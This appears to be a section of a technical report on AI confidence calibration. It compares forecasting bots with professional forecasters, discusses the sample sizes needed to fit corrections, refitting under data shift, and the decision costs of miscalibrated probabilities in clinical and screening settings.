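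Critics objected that the crowd's forecasts were never corrected in the same way. The objection is fair because averages of many people's forecasts are often underconfident, and a correction might have improved the crowd's score too. The crowd scored 0.0018 worse than the corrected system, and a correction could close that gap by moving a typical forecast about four percentage points closer to the true rate. The system's own correction improved its score by 0.0065, which corresponds to a move of about eight points.

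Comparing the corrected system with the crowd's published forecast is a reasonable way to test whether the system is useful, since a user could choose between those two forecasts. Testing whether the system understands the world better than the crowd requires correcting both forecasts or neither, and the crowd was ahead when neither was corrected.

Neither gap is large enough to support a strong conclusion. If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 80% and 85%, their Brier scores on that question differ by at least 0.0175, almost ten times the final gap between the system and the crowd. A few surprising outcomes among the 177 questions could easily have reversed which of the two scored better.

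The test itself is also in doubt. Metaculus considers it plausible that the system's searches returned leaked answers, because of confusion about cutoff dates and errors in the dates Google gives to articles. An informal attempt to repeat the result on different questions failed.

Leaked answers would distort the correction as well as the score. They make a system look underconfident, so the fitted slope comes out too high and would make the system overconfident in live use. They would also hide blunders, since a bot that has misread the situation may still find an article that gives the outcome.

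### How the bots compare with professionals

Bots are no longer far behind the best human forecasters, as they were in early 2025. In each tournament, Metaculus compares the median forecast of the ten best bots with that of ten Pro Forecasters, whom it selected for their records. The bots receive a peer score with the professionals as their only competitor, so zero means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages for every season.

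| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference of 0.26 points isn't statistically significant (p = 0.935). When Metaculus ranked everyone separately, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another benchmark. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

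These results make it unlikely that the best bots' combined forecasts were generally exaggerated by much. If the bot team had known exactly as much as a well-calibrated professional team but had doubled its log-odds, it would have stated 94% for an event with a true chance of 80% and trailed the professionals by about 11 points on average. For an event with a true chance of 67%, it would have stated 80% and trailed by about 5. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the bots trailed by 1.25 points overall, with a margin of error of 3.6, and by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions. The bots could have exaggerated as much as in these examples only if they had also known considerably more than the professionals.

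The pattern of wins and losses suggests that rare blunders weren't the team's main problem either. A team that forecast well but occasionally blundered would win most questions by a little and lose a few by a lot. But in spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, and many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the professionals' wins.

A more confident team can produce this pattern against an equally accurate but more cautious one. Suppose the professionals give 90% to events that happen 85% of the time, and the bots give the same events 80%. Relative to the bots, the professionals gain 12 points on each event that happens and lose 69 on each that doesn't, so they win 85% of the questions but end up about level. Somewhat more caution on the bot team could therefore explain the spring results, but so could differences in what the two teams knew.

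There is some evidence that single systems can be underconfident as well. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes forecasting agents, including one running Claude Opus 4.6, that were too cautious about stating conclusions their evidence supported. It presents these cases as exceptions, but a builder with a strong current bot still shouldn't assume that its forecasts need general shrinkage, or reuse a correction that suited the bots of early 2025.

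Blunders affect a single bot more than the ten-bot team, because the team takes the median of its members' forecasts. If two bots give an event 5% and 8%, and a third misreads the question and gives it 99.9%, the median is 8%, so the third bot has almost no influence. The mean is 38%, and capping each forecast at 97% would lower it only to 37%. A builder who can run several independent forecasts should therefore take the median before considering a cap. A cap still offers protection when most of the forecasts share the same mistake, such as misunderstanding a convention about dates, because the median fails in that case.

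## Whether past results are numerous enough and still apply

Before correcting a system, a builder should check that its apparent overconfidence isn't bad luck. Suppose it gives 95% confidence to 20 answers and gets three of them wrong. Its accuracy is only 85%, but a perfectly calibrated system would get three or more wrong 7.5% of the time.

Three misses in 20 answers given at 95% confidence are still some evidence of overconfidence, because they are about four times as likely from a system that is right 85% of the time as from one that is right 95% of the time. A builder who began by thinking the two equally likely should now think overconfidence about 80% likely. The evidence is weaker if the builder checked many subjects and picked out the one with the misses. Even if a system is calibrated in all ten subjects tested, with 20 answers at 95% in each, there is a 54% chance that at least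 one subject will have three or more misses.

Luck is less likely to explain a high error rate in a larger record. A calibrated system that gave 100 answers at 95% confidence would get ten or more wrong only 2.8% of the time.

### Records without a miss

If a system is wrong with probability m each time, the chance that it gets n answers right in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. For 300 answers and a miss rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a system that has given 300 answers at 99% confidence without a miss could still have a miss rate of 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n after n results without a miss.

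A record of 300 answers without an error is enough to support a stated confidence of 99%, but supporting 99.9% would take about 3,000. The same calculation helps a builder decide when to remove a cap. Under the log score, lowering 99.9% forecasts to 95% improves the expected score if they come true less than 98.7% of the time. Ruling out a rate that low takes about 230 such forecasts in a row without a miss. A bot that makes five a week would need most of a year to collect them.

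### Linked outcomes

All these figures assume that the results are independent, and many aren't. Suppose a system gives 95% to each favourite in 20 elections on the same night. On nine nights in ten, the polls are accurate and each favourite has a 2% chance of losing. On the tenth, the polls overstate every favourite's support and each has a 32% chance of losing. The average chance of losing is 5%, so the system is calibrated. Yet five or more favourites will lose on about one night in 12, compared with one in 390 if the races were independent. A builder who assumed independence would treat five upsets as near proof of overconfidence. On nights when the polls are accurate, about 98% of favourites win, so the same builder might conclude that the system was underconfident.

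A standard formula for the number of independent results that n linked ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes. In this example ρ is about 0.17, so the 20 races are worth about five independent ones. Even a thousand races on that night would be worth fewer than six, so the builder needs results from other nights.

An AI system's results are linked when several forecasts depend on one event or several answers rely on the same mistaken article. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct. Their main experiment had 448 comparisons but only eight judges and eight kinds of task. One correlation in their data was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55 after they accounted for links among the comparisons. If they had treated all 448 comparisons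 as independent, the interval would have been about 0.16 to 0.33, and the correlation would have looked well established.

### Fitting a correction to few results

A builder with a short record should fit only one number, the slope, and pull it toward 1, the value that leaves probabilities unchanged. The table shows what can happen when a builder fits the slope to 20 answers given at 95% confidence by a perfectly calibrated system, without pulling it toward 1.

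| Wrong answers | Chance of this | Fitted slope | 80% becomes | Slope pulled toward 1 | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | infinite | 100% | 1.24 | 84.9% |
| 1 | 38% | 1 | 80% | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.75 | 73.8% | 0.85 | 76.5% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.59 | 69.4% | 0.75 | 73.8% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.47 | 65.8% | 0.66 | 71.4% |

More than a third of the time, the 20 real answers include no misses, and the best-fitting slope then turns every probability above 50% into 100%. To get the pulled slopes, the builder adds 20 imaginary answers at 95% to the record, 19 of them right. These count as much as the 20 real answers, but they would hardly matter after several hundred more real ones.

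Real fits go wrong in similar ways. Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling to 24 answers at a time, and in a fifth of cases the slope fell almost to zero, which gives every answer nearly the same probability. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, had the opposite problem with Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options, such as categories for support tickets. One slope rose to about 80,000 until they limited how far each fitting step could move it.

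Flexible corrections are the most likely to fit noise. Khan and Misri grouped 1,065 questions by type and number of options and fitted a correction to each group. The groups' ECEs averaged 0.143 before correction.

| Method | ECE on the answers used for fitting | ECE on other answers | Answers per group needed to cut the ECE by 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.078 | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.046 | 20 |
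| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.076 | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.074 | 80 |

The two flexible methods seemed perfect on the answers used to fit them, but on other answers they were no better than a single temperature. Platt scaling was the best choice once each group had about 40 answers. The figure of ten for temperature scaling is probably too optimistic for most builders, because Khan and Misri fitted the temperature using the probabilities of all the options, which contain more information than the stated confidence and right-or-wrong result that most builders have.

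Isotonic regression usually needs far more than 80 answers to be safe. In Khan and Misri's smallest group, of 25 questions, it turned every probability into exactly 0% or 100%. They suggest capping its output at 2% and 98%. The documentation for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 results.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) derives how many past results two recalibration methods need. To reduce calibration error to ε, Platt scaling needs a number of results proportional to 1/ε², and histogram binning with B bins needs a number proportional to B/ε². Halving the error takes four times as many results with either method, but binning with ten bins takes roughly ten times as many as Platt scaling because each bin's estimate uses only the results in that bin. Platt scaling has this advantage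 only if the true pattern of errors is close to the straight line it fits on the log-odds scale.

Kumar and colleagues combine Platt scaling with histogram binning. Their method first fits a smooth curve, then sorts answers into bins and gives each answer the average of the curve's values for the answers in its bin. The number of results it needs is proportional to 1/ε² + B, where ε is the error and B is the number of bins. If the constants in the formulas for all three methods were 1, an error of 0.05 with ten bins would take 400 results for Platt scaling, 4,000 for histogram binning and 410 for the combination. In a test with 1,000 results and 100 bins for each class of image, the combination had 35% less error than histogram binning.

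### Checking that the correction worked

The ECE is too high in small samples, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. Khan and Misri calculated that even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of 0.20 in their group of 25 questions and 0.05 in their group of 681. Wide bins can make the ECE too low. Kumar and colleagues found that an image network corrected with Platt scaling seemed to have an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

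Medical statisticians check risk models in much the same way. Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005), in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, suggest at least 100 patients who had the event and 100 who didn't. For an AI system, the rarer outcome is usually a wrong answer. A system that is right 95% of the time would need about 2,000 checked answers to produce 100 mistakes, and one right 99% of the time would need 10,000. This is only a rule of thumb, but most builders have far fewer checked answers, which is another reason to choose a simple correction.

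The test answers should also be newer than those used for fitting. A random split puts answers about the same events, or from the same source, in both sets, so the correction looks better than it will in use. When Khan and Misri split their answers at random, temperature scaling cut the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.073. When they fitted it on six collections of questions and tested it on a seventh, the ECE fell only to 0.099. When they repeated both tests on 33 versions of the model, the correction helped 31 with random splits but only 21 with a separate test collection.

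### The cap's advantage with little data

Defenders of caps can reply that a cap works from the first day, when a builder can't yet estimate a slope reliably.

One objection to setting a cap from a short record is that its level is a guess. Twenty correct answers with no errors are compatible with any accuracy above about 86%, so they are too few to determine whether the cap should be 90%, 95% or 99%. A short record can also reveal a large gap between confidence and accuracy that a cap would barely reduce. For example, a system that states 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time would probably get about eight of 20 answers wrong.

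The defenders are right about the top of the range, where misses are rare. A builder can start with a guessed cap and replace it as results come in, using the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n after n highly confident answers without a miss. A 95% cap stays in place until there have been about 60 such answers, then rises to 98% after 150 and 99% after 300. With one miss, the upper limit is about 4.7/n, so 300 answers would justify a cap of 98.4%.

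This schedule is deliberately cautious because it caps confidence at the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the record. After 300 answers without an error, the best single estimate is higher, at about 99.7% if we start by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely.

### Corrections on unfamiliar data

Even a long record covers only past questions, and new ones may differ. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test of what happens when the data change. They fitted temperatures on ordinary data and then applied them to altered data. They altered images with blurring and 15 other distortions, at five strengths. For predictions of whether people would click on an advertisement, they replaced some of the information with random values.

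| Data | Median ECE, uncorrected | Median ECE, temperature | Upper-quartile ECE, uncorrected | Upper-quartile ECE, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet (images) | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Advertisement clicks | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.149 |

Temperature scaling still helped with images, though it removed a smaller share of the error in the harder cases. It made the click predictions worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections fitted to newer image models helped under mild distortion but could leave calibration worse than no correction under severe distortion. Training networks to be calibrated may work better when the data changes. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, by Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, found that networks trained this way held up better on altered images than ordinary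 networks with temperature scaling.

A correction fitted on one kind of image can make calibration worse on another. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, July 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on identifying food in photographs and stating its confidence. On clean images, the model was right 99% of the time but stated about 90% confidence. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.50 on clean images, which raised the model's confidence and cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest images, where accuracy fell to 22%, the same temperature raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

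The fitted temperature of 0.50 had increased the model's confidence. It doubles the log-odds, so it turns 90% into 98.8%, which is almost exactly right for clean images. But the model's confidence was still about 87% on the darkest images, and the correction raised that to 98%. Ferdous attributes the failure to the nearly constant confidence, which no rescaling can make informative. That is true, but the correction did harm because it raised confidence. A temperature of 2 would have lowered the 87% to 72% and the ECE to about 0.50.

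The correction could do harm without a collapse in accuracy. Raising confidence from 90% to 98.8% brings it closer to the actual accuracy only if that accuracy is above the midpoint, about 94%. Ferdous tested 19 kinds and degrees of image quality, and the correction raised the ECE in five. Accuracy was 93% or lower in all five, and the correction helped in every case where accuracy was 95% or higher. The fitted temperature also depended on very few mistakes. At 99% accuracy, the system makes about one mistake on 100 clean images, and a builder who happened to see three would have fitted a temperature of about 0.63.

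### Moving a correction between tasks

Afrin and Shihab tested the same problem with language models. They fitted corrections to a judge's scores on one task, such as maths, and applied them to another, such as writing code. They also fitted the correction to just 16 checked answers from the new task.

| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
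| Platt scaling | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | Seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling probably transferred poorly because its constant depends on the difficulty of the task it was fitted on, as in the maths results in the section on fitted corrections.

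These were weak judges, with an average Brier score of 0.414 before correction. The best correction brought that to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 earned by always stating 50%, so much of the benefit came from removing bad information. Correction can do more harm to better judges. For four stronger models, Platt scaling fitted to another task worsened the Brier score in 55% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average score by 0.052, while fitting it to 16 answers from the new task improved the score by 0.052.

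Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in accuracy between the old and new tasks was a poor guide to whether an old correction would fail. They also tried a formal test that certifies when an old correction must be failing, but even with 1,024 checked answers it detected only 13% of the failures. Refitting the correction is a better use of the first few checked answers.

Some corrections still work fairly well when the inputs change. When Khan and Misri put their test questions in capital letters, Laya's accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and its average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the normal text reduced the ECE to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitals reduced it to 0.116, so the old correction achieved 63% of the new one's reduction. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that worked well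 on its own data but did worse than raw token probabilities on a different set of maths problems.

Good average results can hide a few large errors. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, took a fixed method for predicting whether a coding agent would succeed and applied it to agents that were new to the method. Errors typically differed by only two to four percentage points from agent to agent. But the predictions were off by about 14 points for successes by GPT-5 mini and 11 points for failures by Claude Opus 4.6, and both errors persisted in repeated checks.

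### When to refit

A new version of the model is the clearest reason to refit the correction. Among 30 retrained versions of Laya, the temperature needed for questions with three to five options ranged from 1.03 to 2.08. For 12-option questions, the original version needed a temperature between about 2.2 and 4.2, depending on how Khan and Misri treated probabilities that had been rounded to zero. Nearly all the retrained versions needed almost no correction on those questions, so using the original version's temperature would have made them badly underconfident.

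A model's past results may no longer apply after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise average accuracy while making some individual answers worse, and that the old model's confidence doesn't explain which ones. Developers seldom report calibration for new models, so users have to build a record for each version themselves. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed reports on major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found that none included a measure of calibration.

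If a system handles several kinds of task, refitting on only the newest results isn't enough. *Continual Calibration* (2026) trained a Llama model on a series of tasks and tracked thresholds meant to guarantee that a set of candidate answers would contain the right one a fixed share of the time. A single threshold fell 12.8 points short of the guarantee when refitted on only the latest task, and 5.6 points short when refitted on all tasks together. Separate thresholds, refitted for each task, came within 0.7 points of the best possible result.

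The builder should also refit when questions start coming from a new source. The first refit can be small. *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models* (Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues, 2004) found that simple updates to medical risk models were better than extensive ones unless the new sample was fairly large. Vergouwe (2017) warns that a model fully re-estimated from a small sample can predict worse than the old one. For a confidence correction, this suggests adjusting the constant first and changing the slope only once there are enough new results.

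How quickly a builder can collect results for a new version depends on the task. For exam questions or maths problems, they can run the new version on the same checked questions and have a full record within hours. Forecasts take longer because the outcomes of old questions may leak to a new model, and new questions take months to resolve. Forecasting bots are improving quickly, so a bot may never have a long record for its current version. Its builder should therefore pull any fitted slope strongly toward 1 and keep a cap.

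Some changes come without warning, so the builder needs to keep checking a random sample of answers. If the corrected confidence is 90%, a reasonable rule is to refit when 16 or more of the next 100 checked answers are wrong. That will happen 4% of the time if the system is still calibrated and 87% of the time if its accuracy has dropped to 80%. Watching the stated confidence isn't enough, because in Ferdous's test it barely changed as accuracy collapsed. Checking answers would have found 16 mistakes after about 20 of the darkest images, and a simple test of image brightness would have caught the problem before the first mistake.

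## What wrong confidence costs in high-stakes use

A wrong probability does damage when it changes someone's decision. The same ten-point error can be harmless in one use and very damaging in another, so a builder needs to know how people will use the probabilities before choosing a correction.

### The threshold for acting

A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who has an infection with probability p. Let C be the cost of treating someone who doesn't have the infection, and M the cost of failing to treat someone who does. Treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not treating has an expected cost of p × M. Treating is the better choice when

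p > C / (C + M)

If failing to treat does four times as much harm as treating needlessly, the threshold for treatment is 20%. Van Calster and Vickers (2015) express the same rule as odds in *Calibration of risk prediction models*. A threshold of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so finding one true case is worth four false alarms. A doctor with this threshold would do no more than five biopsies to find one cancer.

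If the true chance of infection is 40% and a system says 70%, the 30-point error costs nothing, because the doctor treats the patient either way. If the true chance is 10% and the system says 25%, the error is only half as large, but the doctor now treats a patient who should have been left alone. The expected loss from a wrong decision is

(C + M) × the distance between the true probability and the threshold

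With C = 1 and M = 4, that is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, or half the harm of a needless treatment. A small error is most likely to change a decision when the true probability is close to the threshold, which is why *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* warns about miscalibration there in particular. But each such change does little harm, because the two choices were nearly equal. The most harmful errors move a case from far below the threshold to above it, or the reverse, as a blunder can.

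### Automatic approval at 99%

Suppose a hospital system checks medication orders. It approves an order by itself when it is at least 99% sure the order is safe, and sends all others to a pharmacist. This threshold is right if approving an unsafe order is 99 times as bad as having the pharmacist check a safe one.

When the system approves 1,000 orders at 99% confidence, the hospital expects 10 of them to be unsafe. If only 92% of these orders are safe, 80 are unsafe. If a needless check counts as one unit of loss and an unsafe approval as 99, the approvals result in a loss of 80 × 99 = 7,920 units. Sending all 1,000 orders to the pharmacist would have resulted in a loss of 920 units, one for each safe order.

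With a cap at 95%, no order can reach the threshold, so the pharmacist checks every order. This avoids most of the loss but ends the automation, and it would do so even if the system were right on 99% of the orders it rates at 99%. A hospital that wants a pharmacist to check every order can make that the rule without changing the probabilities.

A fitted correction that turns 99% into 92% also sends these orders to the pharmacist, but it could still let orders with higher stated confidence go through without review. If the system exaggerates all log-odds by the same factor, an order with a stated confidence of about 99.98% would have a corrected confidence of 99%. The hospital would need to check around 300 orders at that level, and find them all safe, before relying on the corrected figure.

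The 1,000 orders may also be a mixture, such as 500 repeat prescriptions, of which two are unsafe, and 500 new prescriptions, of which 78 are unsafe. Approving the repeats automatically and checking the rest gives a total loss of 2 × 99 + 422 = 620, about a third less than checking everything. This reduction would be visible if confidence were corrected separately for each group, but not if it were capped.

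Human review prevents harm only if the reviewer catches the errors. If the pharmacist notices half of the 80 unsafe orders, the other 40 still get through. Review then prevents less harm, so the threshold for automatic approval should fall slightly, from 99% to 98%.

### Screening for one danger in 10,000

Setting a minimum probability can do more damage than setting a maximum when the event is rare. Suppose a port screens a million containers for a danger present in 100 of them, or one in 10,000. A needless inspection costs one unit and a missed danger costs 500, so inspection is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%.

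The port's system is calibrated and fairly good at ranking containers by risk. It gives 10,000 containers a 0.8% chance each of being dangerous, and 80 of them are. It gives the other 990,000 a chance of about 0.002% each, and 20 of those are dangerous. The builder then sets a floor of 1% on the estimates, reasoning that no system should assign anything a probability above 99%.

| Policy | Containers inspected | Dangers missed | Total cost |
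|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 0 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Inspect above 0.2%, original probabilities | 10,000 | 20 | 19,920 |
| Inspect above 0.2%, with a 1% floor | 1,000,000 | 0 | 999,900 |

The floor puts every container above the threshold, so following the system's numbers costs 50 times as much as it did without the floor and 20 times as much as inspecting nothing. Anyone who adds up the probabilities to plan for the year will expect 10,000 dangers, a hundred times too many.

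If a missed danger cost only 19 times as much as an inspection, the threshold would be 5% and the floor wouldn't change any decisions, but the annual total would still be a hundred times too high. The floor would also give all the containers the same probability, so a port with time for only 10,000 inspections would find about one danger instead of 80.

### When a risk model is worse than none

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for years, because doctors have long used formulas that estimate a patient's risk. They compare a risk model with two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one. Their usual measure is net benefit, which for a threshold t is

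net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients, and a positive is anyone whose estimated risk is at least t. At a threshold of 20%, each false positive cancels a quarter of a true positive. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces each comparison to one check. A model is better than treating no one if the share of flagged patients who have the condition is above the threshold. It is better than treating everyone if the share of unflagged patients who have it is below the threshold. The port's system with the 1% floor fails the first check because it flags every container and only 0.01% of them are dangerous.

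Van Calster and Vickers simulated large groups of patients to see which errors make a model worse than these simple policies. Overestimating risk could make it worse at decision thresholds above the base rate, and underestimating risk could make it worse at thresholds below. Risk estimates that were too extreme could make it worse on either side of the base rate. Estimates that were too close to the base rate never made the model worse than both policies.

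Hoessly's checks show why timid estimates are safer. Suppose the base rate is 20%, the treatment threshold is 40%, and a timid model gives a patient a risk of 45%. The patient's true risk is further from the base rate than 45%, so it is also above 40% and treatment is justified. A timid model misses some patients who should be treated, but the ones it flags are at high risk. With an overconfident model, a patient given 45% might have a true risk of 30%, and the doctor would treat someone who should not be treated.

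This is the best argument for shrinking a model's probabilities when nobody knows whether they are too extreme or not extreme enough. But it only supports shrinking them toward the base rate, not shrinking them toward 50% or raising low ones to a fixed floor. If a condition affects 1% of patients and the floor is 5%, a doctor who treats at any threshold of 5% or lower would treat everyone.

Doing no worse than treating everyone alike is also a low standard. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) describe a miscalibrated model that beat both treating everyone and treating no one, but would have been substantially more useful after recalibration. They count the lost benefit as harm, which is reasonable if recalibration is easy.

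Van Calster and Vickers built a model from the records of 150 Norwegian patients who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer. It estimated the chance that a patient's remaining lymph nodes held only benign tissue, in which case surgery would be pointless. On 315 patients in Indiana, its calibration slope was 0.53, so its log-odds were nearly twice as extreme as they should have been. At decision thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%, doctors would have done better to treat all the patients alike than to use the model. Recalibration removed the problem, but the researchers tested it on the same patients they had used to fit it.

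A British version of the Framingham score, which estimates the ten-year risk of heart disease, overestimated the risk in a large group of patients. In that group, 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men developed the disease. When the risk threshold for treatment was about 20% or higher, using the score to decide whom to treat was worse than treating no one.

### Language models on clinical questions

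A language model's confidence is useful to a doctor only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 licensing-exam questions from five specialties, each worded three ways. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and only slightly lower, 74.4%, for wrong ones, and the largest gap for any model was about six points.

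The less accurate models in this test tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B had an average confidence of 75.5% but was right 46% of the time, while GPT-4o averaged 63% and was right 73.8% of the time. Correcting them would mean lowering Qwen2-7B's confidence and raising GPT-4o's.

High confidence can also make a threshold for human review nearly useless. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* tested four AI systems and counted a confidence score of 8 or more as high. Gemini 2.0 Pro gave 234 of its 237 answers a score that high. Someone who reviewed only the other three answers would have caught two of its 32 errors.

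Newer models do better on ordinary exam questions. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, then replaced the right answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Right | Average confidence | Wrong with at least 80% confidence | Chose "insufficient information" after the removal | Average confidence after the removal |
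|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

The fourth column matters most to a clinic that reviews only answers below 80% confidence. GPT-4o made about a quarter more errors than GPT-5, but five times as many of its errors would have gone unreviewed.

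GPT-5 was well calibrated on the ordinary questions but became overconfident when the right answers were removed. Its confidence fell by 12 points, while the share of acceptable answers fell by 64. A correction fitted to the ordinary questions would have left its confidence nearly unchanged, so it would not have fixed the problem. The test is somewhat harsh, though, because the questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, which was a reason to avoid the "insufficient information" option.

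Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The questions were otherwise unchanged, and the models' accuracy and confidence barely changed. The researchers treat the steady confidence as a failure to recognize uncertainty, but GPT-5 was right not to lower its confidence, because doing so would have made its calibration worse.

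Some research suggests that a model's confidence does respond to the strength of the evidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had a medical model distinguish probable Alzheimer-type disease from cognitive problems caused by depression. The model's confidence rose as the evidence became clearer, fell when information was missing, and was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Its errors clustered in moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting signs. These are the cases in which a doctor is most likely to want help, and in them the model leaned toward depression and was too confident.

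*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when they were right. A hospital that has access to token probabilities should test them before trying to correct the stated confidence.

A hospital choosing between models should consider accuracy as well as calibration. In the test by Boie and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.060, and was right 88.6% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 had an ECE of 0.094 and was right 90.4% of the time. A fitted correction could remove much of Gemini's calibration disadvantage, but correcting Claude's confidence would not make its answers more accurate.

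These exam results don't show how often patients would be harmed, because some wrong answers are far more dangerous than others. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) uses a more relevant measure, counting an answer as dangerously overconfident only if it is wrong, is clinically high-risk or unsafe, and is given with at least 80% confidence. The 80% threshold is still arbitrary, so a hospital should replace it with one based on the consequences of errors in its own setting.

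### How people use stated confidence

Doctors and analysts rarely apply a threshold exactly when they read a probability, so the effect of a correction also depends on how they respond to the number. Often people see no number and judge confidence from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from three models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Participants' AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

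In one study, opening an explanation with "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. In cases selected so that the wording matched the model's token probability, people's judgments were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet their final answers were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A low confidence score helps only if the reader has a better option than accepting the answer, such as asking a specialist or ordering a test.

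Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested understated confidence directly in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the person.

| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
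|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Understating an AI's confidence by ten points harmed people's decisions about as much as overstating it by ten points. People rejected good advice when the stated confidence was too low and accepted bad advice when it was too high. Fewer than three in ten noticed that the confidence was wrong in either direction.

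In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback during a practice phase. About three quarters then recognized the problem, but they also trusted the AI's answers less, and their results were no better overall. This suggests that builders may not improve results by attaching a note to a miscalibrated number. The experiment didn't test a corrected number with a label explaining the correction, which gives the reader less work to do.

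People can learn to correct an AI's stated confidence themselves if they find out quickly whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged 50 answers from an AI using only its stated confidence, with feedback after each one. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten when the AI was overconfident, and from 62% to 88% when it was underconfident. *Learning to Trust* models this learning as adjusting a slope and a constant on the log-odds scale, which is roughly Platt scaling.

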